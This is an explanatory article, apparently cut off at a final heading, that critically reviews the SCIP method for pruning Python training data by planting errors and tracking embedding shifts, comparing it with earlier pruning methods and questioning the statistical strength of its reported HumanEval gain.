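# Ari Morcos and colleagues on pruning code training data with synthetic corruptions

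## Why prune training data, and the methods this paper started from

Data pruning means removing part of a training set so that a model trains faster or better on the rest. Models that write code are usually trained on a huge scrape of GitHub, the code-hosting site, and nobody has checked most of the files. Some do not run, some run but give wrong answers, and many are near-copies of one another. There are millions of files, so nobody can find the bad ones by reading them all.

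In December 2023 ten researchers, most of them at Meta, proposed synthetic corruption informed pruning (SCIP), an indirect way to find and remove bad code from training data. In *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023) planted errors in Python files and recorded where each damaged copy landed in an embedding space, a kind of map that a trained model makes of its data. The damaged copies tended to move into smaller clusters and away from cluster centres. A model trained without the real files from such places scored 3 percentage points higher on one of two benchmarks. In 2024 five of the same authors found that file length confounded the embeddings, so SCIP may work by removing files of a certain length and may detect few errors.

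Yu Yang of UCLA was the first author and did the work as an intern at Meta. Newsha Ardalani of Meta was the last author, a position that machine-learning papers usually give to a senior supervisor. Ari Morcos was the ninth author, listed at DatologyAI, the company he had just founded, with a footnote that he did the work at Meta. Yang and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at a workshop on efficient language and speech processing at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

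### Tokens, embeddings and clusters

Language models read text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers measure training data in tokens too. Yang and colleagues used the Python files from version 1.1 of The Stack, a public collection of source code from GitHub. These 12.6 million files contained 20.4 billion tokens. Each model trained on about 67 billion tokens, equivalent to a little over three epochs, or full passes, of the unpruned dataset. A model trained on a pruned dataset for the same number of steps completes more epochs because each pass is shorter.

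An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a file, so that files it treats as similar lie close together. SCIP takes its embeddings from StarEncoder, a pretrained code model. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Put file A at (1, 0), file B at (0.8, 0.6) and file C at (0, 1). Each of these vectors has length 1, as SCIP's embeddings do after rescaling, and for such vectors the cosine distance is

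d(x, y) = 1 − x·y,

where x·y means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A and B are 0.2 apart, B and C 0.4, and A and C a full 1.

The k-means algorithm sorts files into k clusters. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every file to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its files, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. With k = 2, the tightest split of the three files puts A and B together and leaves C alone. The average of A and B is (0.9, 0.3), and rescaling it to length 1 gives the cluster's centroid, about (0.95, 0.32). A and B each lie about 0.05 from the centroid, and C lies 0.68 away. SCIP uses only the size of a file's cluster and the file's distance from the cluster's centroid.

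### How the paper measures quality

Yang and colleagues define low-quality data by its effect on a trained model. Write D for the whole dataset, Q for some part of it, and M for the benchmark score of a model θ after training. Q is low quality if

M(θ(D), D_test) < M(θ(D∖Q), D_test),

that is, if the model scores higher without Q. A file full of bugs is not low quality in this sense unless its removal helps, and a tidy, correct file can be. The verdict also depends on the test. The same files may be dead weight for one benchmark and useful for another.

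They used two benchmarks of short Python problems. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems, so each counts for about 0.6 percentage points of the score. Each problem has a function signature, a description and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are small programs that check the answer. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 crowd-sourced problems with three tests each, and the paper used an edited subset of 426. The score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, its estimated pass@1 is c/n.

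Both tests are now too easy for the best models. CodeSOTA, a leaderboard site, lists HumanEval scores from spring 2026 of 97.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 96.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.1% for GPT-5, and describes both benchmarks as largely saturated. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (April 2026), a paper on code models that repair their own mistakes, still used both tests but acknowledges that they were considered relatively easy even by 2025 standards. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 widely used benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) and found high or very high saturation in 29, according to a summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Harder coding tests have also become less useful. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, because of growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding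 capabilities*, 2026).

The saturation of HumanEval has little effect on the comparisons inside the SCIP paper. Its models had 1.5 billion parameters and solved about a quarter of the problems, so a better dataset had plenty of room to raise the score. But saturation does limit what we can infer from a gain of a few points in 2023 about training a model that already solves nearly every problem.

### Three earlier ways to prune by embedding

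Morcos and colleagues compared SCIP with three older methods, all from papers he had co-authored. The oldest is from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), by Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, with Morcos and Surya Ganguli of Stanford as joint senior authors. A neural scaling law is the observed pattern that a model's error falls in proportion to P^−ν, where P is the number of training examples. The exponent ν is often close to zero. For one large language model it was 0.095, so ten times the data lowers the loss by only about a fifth.

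Sorscher and colleagues attribute power-law scaling to redundancy, since each new example in a large random sample mostly repeats information in the earlier ones. They analyzed this mathematically for the perceptron, a very simple neural network that draws one flat boundary between two classes. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" learns the teacher's boundary from them. The closer an example is to the boundary, the harder it is. Without pruning, the student's error falls as 1/P, where P is the number of training examples. If pruning keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, always the hardest ones, the error falls exponentially at first but later only as 1/P. The error keeps falling faster than the power law only if the fraction kept shrinks as the dataset grows.

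According to the theory, keeping the hard examples helps only when data is abundant and the ranking of examples is nearly right. With a small dataset, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the student model has not yet learned the basics. If the ranking comes from a probe model whose boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, pruning to less than 24% of the data gains nothing in the long run. At 20 degrees, that limit rises to 46%. Past the limit, the power law returns.

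The predictions held for images over the range the team tested. Networks trained on three standard image collections (SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) improved faster than a power law when the team pruned larger datasets more aggressively. Those main experiments ranked images by older scores that need human labels. Most such scores did poorly on ImageNet, and the best needed a lot of computation, so the team devised SSL-prototypes (SSL stands for self-supervised learning), which needs little computation and no labels. It embeds every image, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and drops the images nearest their centroids. For the class "black swan", the images nearest a centroid were almost interchangeable, and the farthest were odd one-offs. The method could discard 20% of ImageNet without loss of accuracy.

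*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) directly disputes the stronger claim, that pruning can beat power-law scaling. It argues that methods which score examples one by one generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and therefore cannot beat the power law. This is a serious objection because the exponential result requires aggressive pruning. SCIP removes only 20% of the files, so it is well outside the disputed range and cannot settle the dispute. A test at a single dataset size and pruning fraction may show that one model improved, but it doesn't produce a scaling curve, so it can't show a change in the exponent.

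*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) removes duplicates in meaning, which are items that carry the same content although their pixels or words differ. The method clusters the items' embeddings and compares every pair within each cluster. Where a group of items is more similar than a set threshold, it keeps the one farthest from the centroid and deletes the others. Clustering first saves a great deal of computation because the method doesn't have to compare items across the whole dataset. On part of LAION, a web collection of images with captions, Abbas and colleagues removed half the data with minimal loss of performance, roughly halving the training time. The method is still in use, and NVIDIA documents a deduplication tool that follows the same steps and credits the paper.

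Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) combined SemDeDup and SSL-prototypes in *D4*. They looked through clusters of web text and found some that contained only templated pages, such as advertisements for Nike shoes generated from one form. Such clusters interfere with SSL-prototypes, because k-means places centroids on the copies, and a document's distance from such a centroid is a poor measure of how typical the document is of its topic. D4 therefore runs SemDeDup first, keeps 75% of the documents, clusters those again and only then applies SSL-prototypes.

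A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on a quarter of the source documents selected using D4, reached the same prediction error as one trained on random text in about 20% fewer steps, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens. The source text had already been through ordinary filtering and deduplication, so D4 improved on standard practice. But when Tirumala and colleagues selected more aggressively, results on test text from web crawls and results on other text moved in opposite directions.

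They also tested repeated data. On a smaller model with a budget of 40 billion tokens, two epochs over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 16.10 on text from outside the web crawls. One epoch over 40 billion random tokens gave 16.27, and two epochs over 20 billion random tokens gave 16.39. So repeating well-chosen data can work better than using fresh random data. This is relevant to SCIP because its pruned runs also repeat a smaller set more often.

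All three methods are designed to find surplus data, such as duplicates and typical examples, which may be perfectly good but not worth the computing time. Yang and colleagues wanted to find harmful data instead, and they objected that the earlier rules for picking files were hand-designed. They intended to derive their rule from planted errors. The other way to get clean code data at the time was to have GPT-3.5 write "textbook-quality" examples and to filter data using GPT-4's judgments, which was expensive and made researchers dependent on closed models.

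The older method, SSL-prototypes, deletes examples near a centroid, on the theory that models learn most from outliers. SCIP does the opposite and deletes examples far from a centroid, on the theory that outliers are broken. The first theory is plausible for a curated collection like ImageNet, since people have already removed much of the junk. In raw GitHub files, an outlier could be an unusual and instructive program or a page of meaningless symbols, and distance alone does not distinguish them.

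### Morcos's case for data curation

Morcos draws a broader lesson from this work than the one in the code paper. On 29 August 2025, in Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that with the right use of data "you can actually bend the scaling laws themselves". At the AI Engineer World's Fair the next year, Morcos (2026), in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, said more bluntly, "You can change the exponent." He based the claim on the paper with Sorscher, which he called foundational for his company. The conference's write-up, AI Engineer's *Data Quality Is the Compute Multiplier* (2026), cautions that the pruning results are conditional and do not guarantee that any filter will improve every model, and the theory supports this caution.

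Morcos has a commercial stake in the argument. He is chief executive of DatologyAI, which sells data curation and promotes better data on its website as a "massive compute multiplier". According to AI Engineer's profile *Ari Morcos*, he left Meta in 2023, founded the company that September with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt, and raised $11.65 million and then $46 million. He has also said that firms in this business have strong reasons not to publish their methods. The papers from his Meta years describe their procedures in full, so they are among the better places to check his claims.

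He also argues that people judge data badly. "Humans are not good at this task," he told Latent Space. An example's value, he said, depends on the rest of the training set, which no reader can hold in mind. One good summary of *Hamlet* is worth having, but ten thousand of them are not. He also cited DCLM, an open project on training data for language models. By his account, about 30 graduate students who had spent two years on its filters could not predict better than chance which documents the final filter would keep. This is weaker evidence than he makes it sound, because failing to predict the filter counts against the students' judgment of data only if the filter is right. SCIP removes human judgment only in part, since an algorithm picks the files to delete but people decided which errors to plant.

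In the same interview, he said that as a young researcher he wanted to write papers in two halves, the first explaining why a model is good or bad and the second using the explanation to improve it. The second half usually failed. He would find a property associated with good models and optimise for it, then learn that it "wasn't a causal variable, that was a correlate". He thought data was different because once you understand what makes an example useful, "you can almost always use that insight to make a data set better". SCIP has this two-part form, and the finding about file length raises the same worry about mistaking a correlate for a cause, this time in data.

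Morcos has said less about code. In an undated interview from his time at DatologyAI, Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*, he listed three kinds of data to remove: semantic duplicates, excess redundancy, and plainly bad data. His example of bad data was code that fails to compile, which "is not something that we would wanna show to a code gen model", although he said a model meant for debugging might need some. In 2025 he told Latent Space that a repository's GitHub stars are a poor guide to whether its code helps a model. He credited that result to other researchers and added that simple heuristics such as length had done better, though "nothing was super discriminative". He did not mention the SCIP paper in either interview or in the 2026 talk.

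## What planted errors do to a file's position in embedding space

Applying their definition of low quality directly would have required Yang and colleagues to train a new model without each set of suspect files and check whether its score rose. Each of their training runs used 32 A100 GPUs. They needed a way to identify bad code with less compute, so they created examples of it by damaging existing files.

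Planted errors are only assumed to stand in for low quality in the defined sense. Yang and colleagues report no training on the corrupted files, so they did not measure how much a missing bracket or a wrong comparison harms a model. The harm may be small, because the average file in their dataset has about 1,600 tokens and one wrong comparison leaves nearly all of them unchanged. Training one model on the original files and another on the damaged copies would have tested the assumption.

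One clear advantage of planted errors over real ones is that a damaged copy differs from its original only in the edit, so the edit must have caused any change in its embedding. Buggy files from GitHub also differ from correct files in other ways, such as author, subject and style.

### Four ways to damage a file

Yang and colleagues used four corruptions. They classed two as syntax errors, which stop a file from running, and two as content errors, which let it run but may produce a wrong result. The table shows an example of each corruption and the share of files whose position changed noticeably.

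| Corruption | Original line | Damaged line | Changed cluster | Changed distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed closing brackets | `for i in range(10):` | `for i in range(10:` | 77% | 49% |
| Renamed variables | `counter += 1` | `ctr += 1` | 89% | 57% |
| Altered conditionals | `if a == b:` | `if a != b:` | 2% | 2% |
| Shifted array indices | `value = array[i]` | `value = array[i+1]` | 23% | 20% |

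Python cannot parse the line with the missing bracket, so none of the file runs. The code under the altered conditional runs in exactly the cases where it should not. With the shifted index, the program reads the list item after the intended one, and crashes if there isn't one.

Unlike the missing bracket, the renamed variable doesn't stop Python from compiling the file. The example sets `counter = 0` earlier and never defines `ctr`, but Python looks up a variable's value only when it runs the line that uses it. The program stops with an error if it reaches that line and otherwise runs normally. The paper's main text describes a different corruption, renaming variables to "syntactically invalid names", which would prevent compilation.

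Renaming had the largest effect of the four corruptions. If the appendix's example is typical, files with this corruption would pass a syntax check. In that case, the results would not show that syntax errors move a file in embedding space while logic errors don't.

### How far the damaged copies moved

The team embedded the original files with StarEncoder and sorted them into 100 clusters using k-means, which took about ten minutes on a single GPU. They then corrupted every file in the dataset, applying one type of corruption at a time, and embedded the copies. They checked whether each copy fell in a different cluster from its original and, if so, how much bigger or smaller the new cluster was. They also measured how much the corruption changed the file's distance from the centroid, and treated any change below 0.01 as negligible.

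Among the files that moved, the drift towards smaller clusters and away from centroids was stronger for missing brackets and renamed variables than for the two content errors. The plots of this drift leave out files that didn't move. Only about 2% of the files with altered conditionals moved, so the average shift across all of them is about a fiftieth of the shift plotted.

Removing brackets sent 77% of files to another cluster but changed the distance to the centroid for only 49%, so at least 28% of files switched clusters and ended up about as far from the new centroid as they had been from the old one. Some of these files may have moved far, but many could have barely moved. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Brevity is the soul of wit*, that StarEncoder places short files so close together that 37 of the 100 centroids nearly coincide. Where centroids are that close, a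 tiny shift can put a file in another cluster, so a change of cluster is poor evidence of a large change in its embedding.

### Why errors of logic barely register

A model like StarEncoder learns to produce embeddings from the text of code, without running it. Changing `==` to `!=` replaces one common symbol with another, so the result looks like ordinary Python, and only someone who knows what the program is for can tell that it is wrong. A missing bracket is just as small an edit, but it leaves a sequence of symbols that rarely occurs in code. A renamed variable breaks a pattern repeated throughout the file.

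Some of the difference between 2% and 89% may also come from the number of edits per file. A corruption can only edit code that a file contains, such as comparisons to negate or list indices to shift. Yang and colleagues do not report how many files each corruption left unchanged, or how many edits it made in the others.

Real bugs can be just as hard to detect from an embedding. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares functions that contain security flaws with their patched versions. In CodeBERT, an older code model, the two versions' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 (a distance of 0.0012). Most of the patches were small and local, such as an added boundary check, so the flawed and repaired functions had nearly the same text.

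Training can make embeddings more sensitive to what code does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, built pairs of programs that look alike but do different things, and used the similarity of their embeddings to classify whether they did the same thing. With BGE-M3, a general-purpose embedding model, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.0025, because the model gave almost every pair a high similarity. After the team trained it on such pairs, the score rose to 0.74. So an embedding can carry information about what code does, but training on text alone does little to encourage this.

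### The missing comparison with harmless edits

Each copy differs from its original only in the edit, so the experiment shows that edits move files but not whether the errors are responsible. To test that, the team would have needed a second set of copies with edits that leave the program working. For example, they could change `counter` to `ctr` everywhere in a file, which doesn't affect how the program behaves, and compare that with changing the name in only some places, which introduces an error. Any extra movement in the second case would be the effect of the error.

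Later work with other models suggests that harmless edits would have moved many files too. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote short programs without changing their behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding code that never runs. They kept 4,500 pairs in which the rewritten program still passed all its tests. In all 14 embedding models they studied, which did not include StarEncoder, larger edits moved the embedding farther for every kind of rewrite.

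The amount of text in a file seems to affect its position a good deal. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports that with one code embedding model, CodeXEmbed, a harmless rename of one variable moved a program by a cosine distance of 0.0008. Lengthening the comments, which grew the file from 184 to 801 characters, moved it by 0.0333, about 40 times as far. That is still less than half the average distance between different models' solutions to the same task, 0.0813.

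The direction of the drift also needs a control, because random movement could produce the same pattern. If one cluster held 900 files and another held 100, and a meaningless edit gave each file a one-in-ten chance of switching, about 90 files would move to the smaller cluster and 10 to the larger one. Nine in ten moves would be to the smaller cluster because most files started in the larger one.

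Distance has a similar problem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a step in a random direction is nearly at right angles to the line back to the centroid. By Pythagoras, a file at straight-line distance r that moves by a step of length s ends up about √(r² + s²) away, which is always more than r. It ends up closer to a centroid only if the step happens to bring it near a different one. The drift that Yang and colleagues found may well be stronger than these effects alone would produce, but nobody can tell by how much without harmless edits for comparison.

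### From damaged copies to real files

SCIP then deletes real files from small clusters and from the edges of clusters. The experiment shows where files move when somebody damages them, but justifying the pruning rule requires knowing how many of the files already in those places are bad. Even if damaged files tend to move there, most of the files already there could still be good.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 files are broken, and that 60% of the broken files but only 15% of the sound ones lie in small clusters.

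| | In small clusters | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken files | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound files | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All files | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

A broken file is four times as likely as a sound one to lie in a small cluster. Yet only 60 of the 195 files there are broken, or 31%, because there are so many more sound files to begin with. In general,

P(broken | small) = P(small | broken) × P(broken) / P(small),

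which here is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.195. The base rate in the example is realistic, at least for one kind of fault: *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) found that 9.7% of the Python files in part of a later version of The Stack did not compile.

Deleting the small clusters in this example would still clean up the data, reducing broken files from 10% of the total to 5%. It would also remove 135 intact files. Losing them would matter little if they are repetitive, but could outweigh the gain if they are rare examples of some useful technique.

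The corruption experiment gives the share of copies that moved, but this calculation needs numbers for real files, and a file can move without ending up in a small cluster. Yang and colleagues could have estimated part of the answer with little effort by trying to compile the files in each cluster and comparing the failure rates. That would have caught missing brackets but not the undefined `ctr` or any logic errors.

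Evidence from a related setting suggests that a signal learned from planted bugs may not carry over to natural ones. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in correct programs, including the same change from `==` to `!=`. They then looked for a direction in which the hidden states of the correct and damaged versions differed. Hidden states are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the direction separated the planted pairs with high accuracy, but it did not transfer to its intended use, picking the correct program from several candidates. SCIP uses file embeddings rather than hidden states, and it only requires bad files to be more common in some places than in others, not a judgment on each program. Still, the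 failure is a reason to check real files before trusting a rule derived from artificial damage.

### Later tests of whether embeddings register bugs

For *pydra*, a dataset they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Kitanidis and Hunter took about 9,000 Python examples and generated variants of each, some that still worked and some with bugs. Leading code embedding models were poor at ranking the correct variants above the incorrect ones. Kitanidis and Hunter's analysis suggests that the embeddings were "dominated by token overlap and code length". If the same is true of StarEncoder, a planted error moves a file mainly because it changes the text, rather than because it breaks the code.

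The other features that an embedding reflects depend on the model. Sun and colleagues also found that, with one large general-purpose model, a program's ten nearest neighbours included another program by the same author 97% of the time, but a solution to the same problem in another programming language only 14% of the time. With CodeR, a newer model designed for code, the figures were 48% and 99.6% respectively. A small cluster could therefore be a group of files with an unusual style in one embedding space and an unusual purpose in another. Anyone using SCIP with a different embedding model would first have to repeat the corruption experiment.

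In the most detailed test, *EXECRETRIEVAL* (September 2026), Kapoor and Khan wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and paired each description with one correct implementation and up to four buggy variants. Each variant contained a single deliberate error, most often a change of one character. They ran all the code to confirm that the correct versions passed their tests and the buggy ones failed. They then used 24 search systems, all but one based on embeddings, to find the code that best matched each description.

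The best system, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, ranked correct code first for 33.1% of the descriptions, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.9% to 36.2%. A system that always found the right five candidates and then chose among them at random would score about 20%, and 19 of the 24 systems scored lower. The Google system rarely had trouble finding the right function. With the buggy variants removed, it ranked correct code first 99.3% of the time. Adding back one variant per function reduced this to 67.8%, while choosing at random between the two would give about 50%.

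Wrong comparisons were the hardest errors to detect. Across all the embedding systems, the buggy version matched the description at least as well as the correct one in 48% of cases, which is close to chance. This fits the SCIP result that altered conditionals moved only 2% of files. The small size of the edits cannot fully explain the difficulty, because when Kapoor and Khan put four bugs into the same function, the four embedding models they tested did not do significantly better than with one.

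Kapoor and Khan's benchmark is only indirect evidence about SCIP, because it compares code with a text query, while SCIP compares code with the centre of a cluster of other code. A bug could push a file towards the edge of its cluster without moving it further from a description of what it should do. Kapoor and Khan also excluded variants that failed to parse, so their results do not cover missing brackets, which moved 77% of files to a different cluster in the SCIP experiment.

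## The pruning rule and the first training runs

Yang and colleagues turned the corruption results into a rule with two settings. One is p, the share of files to remove. The other, α (alpha), divides that quota between small clusters and the edges of clusters. The rule has four steps:

1. Embed every file with StarEncoder.
2. Sort the files into 100 clusters with k-means.
3. Starting from the smallest cluster and working upwards, delete files until a share α × p of the dataset is gone.
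4. From the files that remain, delete those farthest from their centroids until the total reaches p.

For a dataset of N files, step 3 removes αpN files and step 4 removes (1 − α)pN. The best-scoring version used p = 20% and α = 0.8. It removed 2.52 million of the 12.6 million files, about 2.0 million because they were in small clusters and about 0.5 million because they were far from a centroid. That left about 10.1 million for training.

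Step 3 removes every file in at least 16 of the 100 clusters, because it deletes 16% of the files by cluster size and the 16 smallest clusters cannot hold more than 16% of the files. If one of those clusters contains an unusual but useful kind of program, the training data may be left with no examples of it. When Sorscher and colleagues pruned image data, every pruning score they tried increased class imbalance, which hurt the trained models, so they added a rule to keep the classes partly balanced. SCIP has no such rule and removes the smallest clusters by design.

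Step 4 deletes the distant files that SSL-prototypes keeps.

### The training runs

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's LLaMA language models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, by continuing its training on the Python files. Each run lasted 56,000 steps, or about 67 billion tokens.

Morcos and colleagues compared SCIP with no pruning, random pruning, SSL-prototypes, SemDeDup and D4. They also tested each half of SCIP separately, deleting only files in small clusters (α = 1) or only distant files (α = 0). Every pruning method removed 20% of the files.

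Random pruning is the most useful control. SCIP removed about a quarter of the tokens, so its model made about 4.4 passes through its data, compared with 3.3 for the unpruned model. The extra repetition could help or hurt regardless of which files were removed. Random pruning removed a fifth of the tokens, which gave about 4.1 passes, so a difference between SCIP and random pruning is mostly due to the choice of files.

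All the runs had the same number of steps, so their final scores measure the quality of the data and not any saving in computing time. Pruning added a little time, since clustering took about 2% as long as training. It can still save time overall if the pruned run reaches a good score early. With images, Sorscher and colleagues found that extra passes over the pruned data often improved a model, but that the improvement levelled off before the run was as long as one on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues reported that training with SCIP took fewer steps to match the unpruned model on HumanEval.

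These are the final pass@1 scores:

| Files removed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Random | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| SSL-prototypes | 23.8% | 32.2% |
| SemDeDup | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| D4 | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| Small clusters only | 23.2% | 35.0% |
| Far from centroids only | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| SCIP, combined (α = 0.8) | 28.0% | 33.0% |

The combined rule had the best HumanEval score, 3 points above no pruning, but scored 0.4 points below no pruning on MBPP. It beat random pruning by 4.0 points on HumanEval and 1.1 points on MBPP. The three older methods did worse than no pruning on both tests.

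The two halves of SCIP gave conflicting results. Deleting small clusters produced the best MBPP score in the table but lowered the HumanEval score by 1.8 points. Deleting distant files raised the HumanEval score but produced the worst MBPP score. If the small clusters and the distant files were both full of broken code, deleting either should have raised both scores, or at least not lowered them. Different kinds of training data may help on each benchmark, though chance could also explain the pattern.

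SCIP's combined score of 28.0% on HumanEval is also odd. It is higher than the score from either kind of deletion alone, even though four fifths of the files SCIP deleted came from small clusters and deleting only small clusters gave 23.2%. The two kinds of deletion might complement each other, but the table doesn't show how.

The distant-files rule is the opposite of SSL-prototypes, since it deletes the farthest fifth of the files instead of the nearest fifth. If the two rules use the same clusters, both keep the middle 60%, so three quarters of each training set is the same. Deleting the distant files scored 3.0 points higher than SSL-prototypes on HumanEval but 1.4 points lower on MBPP. The HumanEval result supports the theory that outliers in GitHub code are junk, while the MBPP result supports the older theory that outliers are worth keeping.

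### Three points is five problems

Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the unpruned model solved 41 and the SCIP model solved 46.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For a test with n pass-or-fail questions and a score of s, the standard error is

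SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.25 and n = 164, this is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. So the uncertainty in a single HumanEval score is already larger than the 3-point gain.

Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. If they are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is then about −6.5 to +12.6 points. Even the widest gap in the HumanEval column, 7.3 points between SCIP and SemDeDup, is only about 1.5 standard errors.

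This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones right. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the shared part of the variation. If the two models' results were correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.4 points. The true correlation could be higher, but calculating it would require each model's result on every question.

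A five-problem lead on HumanEval cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, even in a problem-by-problem comparison. The evidence would be strongest if the SCIP model solved every problem that the unpruned model solved, plus five more, because the models would then disagree on only five problems and the SCIP model would solve all five. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all come out the same way one time in sixteen, or 6.25%, just above the threshold. Any other pattern of answers with the same totals gives weaker evidence.

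MBPP has more problems, so its scores are a little more precise. The paper describes 426 problems, but the runs may have used all 500 in the benchmark's standard test set. The single-run scores all match whole numbers of problems out of 500, and two of them are impossible with one attempt at each of 426 problems. In either case, the standard error of one score is a little over 2 points, so the 1.6-point gain from deleting small clusters is also well within the noise.

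### How much a repeated run can differ

The standard errors above reflect uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Training is also random, and a second run on the same data would have produced a slightly different model. Yang and colleagues repeated only the random-pruning condition with different seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices), so each of the other scores comes from one run.

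Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured this kind of variation directly in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Aaditya Singh was second author of both that paper and SCIP. The team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. At the end of training, the models solved 11.9% of HumanEval on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Averaged over checkpoints throughout training, the standard deviation was 1.1 points.

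If the scores of SCIP's models had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, two runs on identical data would differ by 3 points or more about one time in five. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, this would happen about one time in twenty. Neither standard deviation applies exactly to SCIP. Its models all began from the same pretrained weights, which should make their scores more alike, but they also solved about twice as many problems, and scores in that range have more room to vary. Training SCIP and the unpruned baseline three times each would have measured this variation directly, with four more runs in total. Singh and colleagues repeated their runs the following year, training on three random halves of the dataset to get error bars.

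The faster training was measured in the same two runs, so it is not independent evidence of a gain. If chance raised one run's final score, it might also have raised that run's scores at earlier checkpoints.

### Choosing alpha on the test

Yang and colleagues picked α = 0.8 by training models with several values and comparing them on the same benchmarks that they used to report the final result. The HumanEval scores were:

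| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 26.8% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 28.0% | 23.2% |
| Problems solved | 44 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 46 | 38 |

A real effect of α should be fairly smooth, because pruning with neighbouring values deletes mostly the same files. The training sets for α = 0.8 and α = 1, for example, share at least 95% of their files, yet the scores differ by eight problems. The score also drops by seven problems between 0 and 0.2, then rises by seven between 0.6 and 0.8. It is hard to see why distant files would be harmful at one mixture, harmless at the next three and harmful again after that, so noise is the easier explanation.

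The average of the six scores is 24.7%, slightly below the 25.0% of the unpruned model. So picking one of the six α values at random would, on average, have given no gain on HumanEval.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the chosen rule is. If six rules were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, the highest score would be about 2.2 points above the true level on average, which is most of the 3-point gain. The usual remedy is to choose the rule on one set of problems and report its score on another. MBPP could have been used to choose the rule and HumanEval to score it, or the reverse.

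Another available measure, how well a model predicts the text of a correct solution, was less noisy than pass@1. It doesn't require the model to write a solution. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied how well benchmarks distinguish between models trained on different data. They divided the spread of scores across 25 training datasets by the random variation between the last few checkpoints of a run. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching from pass@1 to the prediction measure raised this signal-to-noise ratio from 6.1 to 25.1 on HumanEval and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP.

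When Heineman and colleagues used pass@1 to rank datasets with 150-million-parameter models, they correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for 1-billion-parameter models 74% of the time on HumanEval and 68% on MBPP, where guessing would give 50%. With the text-prediction measure, they were right more than 95% of the time on both. SCIP's models had seen much more code than theirs, so pass@1 may have been more informative in that 2023 experiment. But Yang and colleagues could have computed the text-prediction measure for all their finished models without further training.

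### Did the corruptions matter?

If the gain is real, it shows that removing data from certain regions of the embedding space helps, but it doesn't show whether synthetic corruptions were needed to find those regions.

SCIP uses two properties of a file, the size of its cluster and its distance from the centroid. Pruning from either end of each scale gives four simple rules, which delete files in small clusters, in large clusters, near the centroid, or far from it. One of these, SSL-prototypes, already existed. Without corrupting any files, a researcher could have tested the other three with three training runs and then mixed the best two. The corruption experiment saved some of this work by suggesting which ends to try, but it could not suggest a value for α, which heavily affected the final score.

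None of the eight conditions deletes files from the largest clusters, the natural comparison for deleting from the smallest. If deleting from the largest had scored just as well, the drift of corrupted files towards small clusters would have been a poor guide to what to remove. A stricter test would take several embedding models for which the corruption experiment gives different predictions, record those predictions before training, and check whether the best pruning rule changes to match them.

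Deleting distant files might also help for another reason, which comes from Morcos's earlier work. According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, a model with little data should keep the easy examples, which in SSL-prototypes are the ones near the centroids. SCIP's dataset had fewer than 14 tokens for each of the model's parameters, and the model went over it several times, so data may have been scarce in the theory's sense. If so, deleting distant files could help even if nothing is wrong with them. However, the theory concerns perceptrons trained from scratch, so it may not apply to a pretrained language model.

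### One model size and one pruned fraction

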